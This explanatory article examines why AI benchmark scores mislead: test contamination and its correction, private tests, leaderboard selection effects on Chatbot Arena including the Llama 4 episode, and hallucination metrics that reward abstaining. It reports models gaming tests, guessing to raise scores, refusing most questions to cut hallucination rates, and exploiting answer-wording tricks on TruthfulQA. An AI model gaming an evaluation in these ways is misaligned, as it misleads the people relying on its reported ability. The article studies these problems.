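*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately leak some test questions. A developer would choose questions at random, add a known number of copies of each to the training data, and keep others out. Knowing which of these questions the model had seen, the developer could use them to convert a detector's raw score, such as Min-K%, into a probability that the model had seen a given question. The detector could then estimate which of the remaining questions had leaked by accident.

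For question i, let yᵢ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let mᵢ be the estimated probability that the question leaked, and qᵢ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. The corrected score is

(1/n) · Σ [ mᵢqᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ ].

The model's actual result counts if a question almost certainly didn't leak, but the estimate qᵢ replaces it if the question almost certainly did. Wei and colleagues base qᵢ on how confidently a different language model gives the right answer.

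A simpler estimator does without qᵢ and gives less weight to questions that probably leaked:

Σ (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ).

A model that gets all 200 leaked questions right on a 500-question test, and 180 of the other 300, scores 76%. If the detector identifies the leaked questions perfectly, the simpler estimator gives 180/300, or 60%. This is correct if the leaked questions are typical. If they are harder, and the model would have solved only 30% of them by itself, the true figure is (60 + 180)/500, or 48%. The full estimator can give this figure if its estimates of qᵢ are good. Setting every qᵢ to zero would give the Anti-Hack score, which is 36% here.

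Wei and colleagues tested the method on the Hubble models, which come in matched pairs. Only one model in each pair trained on copies of test questions, so the other shows what the first would have scored without the leak. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Simpler estimator | Full estimator |
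|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full estimator works very well when many copies of random questions have leaked. But if the leaked questions are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and the correction adds an 11-point error to a score that was almost accurate. A developer would need some idea of which questions tend to leak before relying on the corrected score.

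Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the simpler estimator's detector. Calibrating on planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well when the leak was heavy, so a developer may not have to plant questions from every benchmark. Estimating qᵢ took several hundred questions.

The experiment covered only exact copies, so it doesn't show whether the method can correct for paraphrases. The method also depends on the developer's cooperation. Some developers might cooperate, since the developers of the Apertus models have already planted text in their training data to study memorisation.

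### Questions newer than the model

A benchmark's makers can also keep writing new questions. A model can't have trained on a question written after its training data was collected, which is why Wu and colleagues used newer competition problems to check Qwen2.5. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) credits monthly updates with slowing leakage on LiveBench, which publishes its questions after using them. But the updates have to continue indefinitely, and the paper points out that LiveBench depends on a single team's willingness to keep making them.

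Renewal also makes scores from different months hard to compare. If one model scores 60% in January and another 65% on new questions in June, the second may be better or the June questions may be easier. Item response theory, a method from school testing, can separate the two. The version that CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses to combine benchmarks gives the probability that model i solves question j as

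1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the question's difficulty. If several models answer both the January and the June questions, an evaluator can estimate the difficulty of both sets on one scale. Leaks can distort this too. If those models had trained on the January questions, the June questions would look harder than they are.

Researchers also use the term "dynamic benchmark" for a design in which people search for examples that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on them, and the cycle repeats. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress under this design can stall after a few rounds. The result is about training better models on these failures, so it doesn't undermine the use of fresh questions to measure existing models.

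Choosing questions that current models fail can also bias a comparison. Two equally good models might each solve half of a large pool of questions, with no relation between which ones they solve. If the test's makers keep only the questions that the first model failed, it will score 0% and the second about 50%. Wohnig and colleagues argue that Humanity's Last Exam has this flaw, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no standard criteria for evaluating dynamic benchmarks.

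### Government tests and developers' figures

CAISI has compared developers' claims with its own results, including some from private tests. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

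The July assessment gives results for five models on a public coding test and on PortBench.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Exposure could explain the difference by having inflated GLM-5.2's public score, but the two tests also require different skills. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and loses by 17 on PortBench, so large shifts between tests aren't confined to Chinese models.

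The use of private tests does not explain all of DeepSeek's poor results. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity test that CAISI describes as public. DeepSeek may have chosen to publish results from benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to produce a particular result.

But CAISI is not a neutral party. According to a NIST announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's finding that the American lead is growing with an independent index that shows the lead staying roughly constant.

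The US government is investing further in private tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on exclusive data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISI, since renamed CAISSI. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that the data had to be held out for people to trust the results.

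### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the scores until the benchmark's owner finds any errors. OpenAI could examine the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro because Scale AI had published them, but no outsider can do the same for PortBench. In 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

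Testing a model can also reveal the questions to its developer. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own servers, so their developers never received the tasks. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which necessarily received the tasks. If PortBench leaked this way, the leak would favour the American models. There is no evidence that it did, and the services would not have received the hidden tests used to score the answers. CAISI acknowledges a similar risk in its note on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, where it explains that "semi-private" means a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

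A company that funds a private test set may have access to it from the start. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and could see most of them with their solutions, although Epoch withheld some. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but a developer can also benefit from problems in other ways, such as using them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's score on problems it could see is therefore harder to interpret than a rival's score on the same problems.

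Wohnig and colleagues propose a way to make secret tests easier to check. Before a test, its makers would publish a hash, a short code computed from the questions and answers that changes if anyone alters them. Afterwards they would reveal a random sample, so that others could look for errors and confirm that those questions hadn't been changed. Each round, the makers would retire some questions and add new ones. Models would run in a sealed environment so that developers couldn't collect the questions. The developer of a closed model would probably have to hand over the model's weights or let outsiders control the servers that run it. The proposal exists only as a prototype, called PeerBench.

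## How choosing the best of many results distorts leaderboards

Even if no model has seen a test's questions, the model at the top of the ranking is probably there partly because those questions happened to suit it, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the highest bidder is often the one that most overestimated the field's value. A developer can increase the effect by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

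### Ten equal models

Suppose ten models would each solve 60% of all tasks of a certain kind, and an evaluator tests them on 50 of those tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 71%, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true figure, and the lowest will average about 49%. The leaderboard would show an average gap of more than 20 points between equally able models. On 50 new tasks, the winner would score 60% on average and have a one-in-ten chance of coming first again.

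Adding competitors increases the effect slowly. The best of 20 averages 1.87 standard errors above its true score, and the best of 50 averages 2.25. A longer test reduces the effect. With 500 tasks, the best of ten would score about 63%. The effect is also smaller when models tend to fail the same tasks. If their results on each task have a 0.5 correlation, the winner on the 50-task test would average about 67.5%.

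### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

LMArena, the site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. Users write their own requests and can declare a tie. They learn the models' names only after voting, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

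πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A beats model B in three-quarters of their battles, A is three times as strong as B. If B beats model C in two-thirds of theirs, B is twice as strong as C. A is therefore six times as strong as C and should win six out of seven battles against it, even if the votes include no battles between them. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of battles.

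Arena can also add terms to the formula to account for other influences on a vote, such as an answer's style. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a term in May 2026 because users in a new type of battle tended to favour the answer on the left.

### Private tests and unequal data

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and it publishes a score only if the developer releases the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated who used this option and who received the site's data. They combined records of two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

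The published records left out private models, so the researchers collected about 5,800 more battles in early 2025 and asked each unnamed model who had made it. Twenty-seven private models appeared to be Meta's, in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten appeared to be Google's. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about its maker. They also cover only three months, so other companies may have tested as many versions before their own launches.

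A developer that runs its own model for Arena also receives the users' requests and can learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a daily maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

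Arena replied that the study put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure excludes open-weight models such as Llama and counts only fully open-source ones. The study's figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly agree on the numbers. Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, which it says improves the experience for users.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models included only 47. This can distort the ratings of the remaining models, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all battles take place under the same conditions, but users' requests change over time. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

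### How much private testing adds

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer whose model versions had an average rating of 1,200. Publishing the best of 20 versions instead of a single one raised the published rating by about 50 points. In another simulation, a developer with weaker models overtook one with stronger models by testing several versions while its rival entered only one.

Arena replied that the effect was much smaller. It simulated submissions of identical models and found that the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar gain of about 14 points, since a rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models. The gain shrinks as the chosen model receives new votes.

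Arena's estimate covers only luck, while the 50 points also include real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections to an earlier form of the simulation, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if every developer uses the benchmark this way, but if one enters the best of 27 versions and another enters its only version, the ranking compares one company's best attempt with the other's typical one.

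In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this point. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions of a top model its developer had tested and what the other versions had scored.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. Two identical copies of a small model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was only noise. But a developer that can keep the higher of two noisy ratings still benefits until enough new votes correct it.

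Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of them appeared less often than commercial rivals. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers counted four on the main leaderboard and said they had entered them for the study. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other customers.

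### Tuning to voters' taste

A developer can also train a model to please Arena's voters. To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

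| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. MMLU is also a limited check. Practice at answering users' requests probably wouldn't teach a model many new facts, so the model may have become more helpful in conversation without improving on MMLU.

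Part of the gain could carry over to the real leaderboard because users repeat requests. The researchers found that 7.3% of the December 2024 requests they examined appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's requests has already seen a small part of the next month's test.

Voters may also reward features that have little to do with an answer's quality. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. Arena's style adjustment should reduce this advantage, but it can only correct for features it measures.

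### The Llama 4 episode

A model tuned for leaderboard voters can be very different from the one the public receives, as happened with Llama 4. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, ranked second on LMArena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta described this version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site.

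Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not make clear that it was releasing a different model from the one that achieved the result. A Meta executive denied accusations of manipulation, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

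Willison records that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to the site. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put that version in 32nd place, below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luck is a poor explanation for so large a fall, because the two versions were different models. Singh and colleagues could not tell whether Meta had entered its highest scorer, because they could not see the ratings of Meta's other private versions.

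The episode returned to the news in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

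Mixing models like this can produce a set of results that no single model achieved. Suppose one version scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another scores the reverse. A table showing the better score in each subject would list 80% for both. LeCun's account fits what Meta had disclosed about its Arena entry, but he may not have had direct knowledge of the rest. He had recently said that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama.

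### What Arena has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its release. This addresses the problem of lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in the developer's choice of which version to release. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers models that receive a public score shortly before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

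Developers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time, but the policy does neither. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models. New votes won't remove an advantage gained this way, because a version that suits the voters' taste will suit new voters too.

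### Correcting for luck

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck adds to the top scores on ordinary benchmarks. ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art".) Their method reruns the contest many times on random selections of its own tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, most of them a model combined with agent software, it works as follows:

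1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Take the entry that comes first, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less effect on a longer test.

The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score, and the same steps work for every other rank. Each draw uses fewer than 500 tasks so that chance differences are large enough to reorder nearly equal entries. With 500 tasks, an entry that was lucky the first time would keep too much of its lead, and the method could misjudge how much luck had affected the order.

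The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

The same draws show which ranks an entry could plausibly hold. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each entry a range containing at least 80% of its ranks across the draws. For both leaders, this range ran from first to sixth. They grouped neighbouring entries into a tier if all their ranges shared at least one rank. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified had 13 entries with 80% ranges and 24 with 95% ranges.

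Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. On 12 benchmarks, several entries shared the leading tier. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
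| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

Even the largest adjustment is well below the 11 points in the example of ten equal models. Real models differ in ability and tend to fail the same tasks, and both reduce the effect of luck. A longer benchmark reduces the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

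To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and then scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. The researchers warn that the method can sometimes overcorrect.

The method also corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so the figure of 78.3% still includes any points that models gained on SWE-bench Verified from having seen the answers. It cannot account for unpublished versions either. If a developer tests 27 versions and enters one, the calculation treats that version as the developer's only attempt.

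### First place and the order of models

Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that a ranking can be right even when all the scores are wrong. At the top of SWE-bench Verified, luck distorts the ranking more than the scores. The two leading entries' scores are too high by about a point, but either entry could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth. Relying on the scores would mislead a buyer only slightly, but first place gives the buyer little reason to prefer an entry to several others in the leading tier.

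The defence is stronger for larger differences. The 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified fall into 15 tiers, and luck is unlikely to explain why an entry is in the first tier rather than the tenth. Similarly, on the rebuilt ImageNet test, the order hardly changed overall, but the models at the very top swapped places.

Private selection is a problem even when the differences are large. As with leaked questions, the ranking mostly stays the same if every developer benefits equally, but it can change if only a few do. Readers can't tell which has happened without knowing how many versions each developer tried, and Arena's policy doesn't require developers to disclose that number.

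## Why a low error or deception rate need not mean an honest model

Leaderboards that rank models by how rarely they make false statements or lie can be mistaken for measures of honesty. An error is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the test questions it failed to get right. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, an Italian commentary, misreported this as the model lying in 86 cases out of 100 when it doesn't know something.

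### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and abstention

A statement is accurate if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. A witness who misremembers a blue car as red and reports a red car is honest but inaccurate. If he remembers a blue car but says it was red to protect a friend, he is lying, even if the car really was red. For a language model, "belief" usually means the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't push it towards a different one.

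Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it will rain on about 70 of them. She would still be wrong about 30 times if she had to say "rain" on each of those days, so good calibration doesn't guarantee few errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that even under ideal conditions a model that predicts text well should sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

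A model that always abstains, or declines to answer, makes no factual errors, but it isn't necessarily honest. If it says "I don't know" when it could give the right answer, that statement is false. A test that only sorts answers into right, wrong and missing cannot distinguish this from real ignorance.

### How AA-Omniscience marks answers

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models must answer without search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

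Another model sorts the answers into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the overall score is

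100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

and the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. People may easily mistake this for the chance that an answer from the model is wrong, which can be very different.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, model A gets 500 right, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 200. Model B gets 100 right, gets 90 wrong and abstains on 810.

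| Model | Overall score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 300 / 500 = 60% | 300 / 800 = 37.5% |
| B | 1 | 90 / 900 = 10% | 90 / 190 = 47% |

B has a much lower hallucination rate than A, but the answers B gives are more likely to be wrong than A's. B still makes fewer false statements in total, so it may be the safer choice if a wrong answer does great harm and a missing one does little.

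The same thing happened in the launch results. In the table, the last column and Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures. The last column ignores partially correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 46% |
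| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, yet their answers were wrong about equally often. Haiku mostly achieved its low rate by answering less.

The overall score is harder to improve by abstaining, because it also gives credit for correct answers. But only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but considered it rare in practice, because even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

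### Models that hardly answer

Six months later, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a very small and much more cautious model that declined to answer the vast majority of the questions. It scored −1, while other models of its size scored between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed its hallucination rate as 1%, the lowest of any model. Together, its score and hallucination rate imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly.

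On the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked why it was beating the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and took the result to mean that it was the most truthful model available. OpenBMB replied that a small model can do well on this measure by frequently refusing to answer, and that readers should also look at its accuracy and how often it answers. For this reason, the lab had not advertised the result.

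Artificial Analysis described abstaining instead of guessing as "the more honest posture". That is fair if the model abstains because it lacks the answer, but a low hallucination rate doesn't show why it abstained. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 400 right and 600 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%. Its developer then makes it refuse a random 90% of questions. It now gets 40 right and 60 wrong and abstains on 900, so the rate falls to about 6%. Yet 60% of its answers are still wrong, and it is no better at identifying which questions it can answer.

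Answering a question correctly instead of abstaining can't lower the hallucination rate, because it leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged and makes the denominator smaller. Tuning a model only to minimise this rate would therefore produce one that never answers.

OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, was less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% right, so about 70% of its attempts were wrong. Its "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, was 78%. xAI's Grok 4.20, a far more capable model, had scored the same 78% in March, which The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported as a record.

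### Standings in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on the new version at the start of November, at 54. Its hallucination rate was 11%. It must therefore have got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, so about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong.

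Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of its answers right, and had an overall score of 46. That implies that it got 22% of all the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. This is six times as high as Carbon's rate, although Fable answered more questions correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. But Argon wasn't among the top three overall, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

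Leaked questions probably don't explain these results. Across 86 models, overall scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was −0.2 points. But a habit of refusing to answer would affect both sets equally, so this comparison could not detect it.

Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its Intelligence Index, a combined ranking of general ability. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. Under these weights, model A in the invented test would earn 7 of the 15 points, model B would earn 5.5, and a model that never answered would earn 5.

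### One model with very different rates

A model's hallucination rate also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that a few hours later these figures were 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of performance.

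The 51% and the 2% don't contradict each other, because Artificial Analysis and OpenAI measured different things. AA-Omniscience uses questions chosen to be hard and leaves every correct answer out of the denominator. A buyer who saw only the 51% would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the 2%. Results can vary almost as widely within one company's tests. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart covering seven of its models on three tests, shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7%.

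A test can also miss errors by checking the wrong part of an answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark in which models hold three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The researchers checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the model's claim. On research questions, web search reduced the rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% and the rate of unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Checking only whether the sources existed would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

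### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues partly blame ordinary benchmarks for the persistence of hallucinations. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing can't lower the score.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions and would get about a quarter of the rest right by guessing. A model that answers "I don't know" to the rest scores 60%, while one that guesses scores about 70% but also gives about 300 false answers. A developer who chose by benchmark score would release the model that guesses.

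Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but could still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. They therefore doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while most of the popular benchmarks reward guessing.

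Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to penalise errors accordingly. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 90% raises the penalty to 9 points.

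AA-Omniscience's overall score deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. But its instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, require confidence without specifying a number. A model that took this to mean 90% would abstain on many questions where answering would have raised its score. If the instructions stated the threshold, the test would no longer depend on how a model interprets "confident".

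The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from that reward. OpenBMB's results suggest that developers can already train models to abstain, but instructions alone may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

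### Passing a truthfulness test without the questions

A model can also do well on a test of truthfulness by exploiting the way the test's makers wrote the answers. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. In its original multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and several incorrect ones.

One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Two of the four options say, in different words, that it is about smoking cannabis. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can discard both without knowing the song. Another trick is to choose the option that differs most from the others, because the wrong answers are often variations on one popular mistake.

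A simple program that combined the two tricks answered about 67% of a sample of 256 questions correctly without seeing any of them. Random guessing would have scored 22%. GPT-4, which could see the questions, had scored 60% on this version of the test at its release.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that TruthfulQA's creators designed the test for written answers. They included many paraphrases so that a marker could recognise different wordings, and these later became options in the multiple-choice version. Evaluators then began to show models all the options at once, which lets models use tricks such as the one Alex Turner, an AI researcher, had pointed out. The creators released a new version with two options per question. Models' scores on it closely matched their old scores, so the creators concluded that models given no worked examples had probably not been using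 the tricks.

That defence of the old results is reasonable, but the wording of the answers still gives some clues. *Judging by the Cover* found that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Training on such questions could teach a model to prefer answers that start with "No".

In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise hallucinations, the false answers tended to be longer than the correct ones. A rule that labelled any answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination was right 93% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-3.5. Evaluators can check for flaws like this by hiding the questions and seeing whether a model or a simple rule still scores well above chance.

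### Tests that measure a different trait

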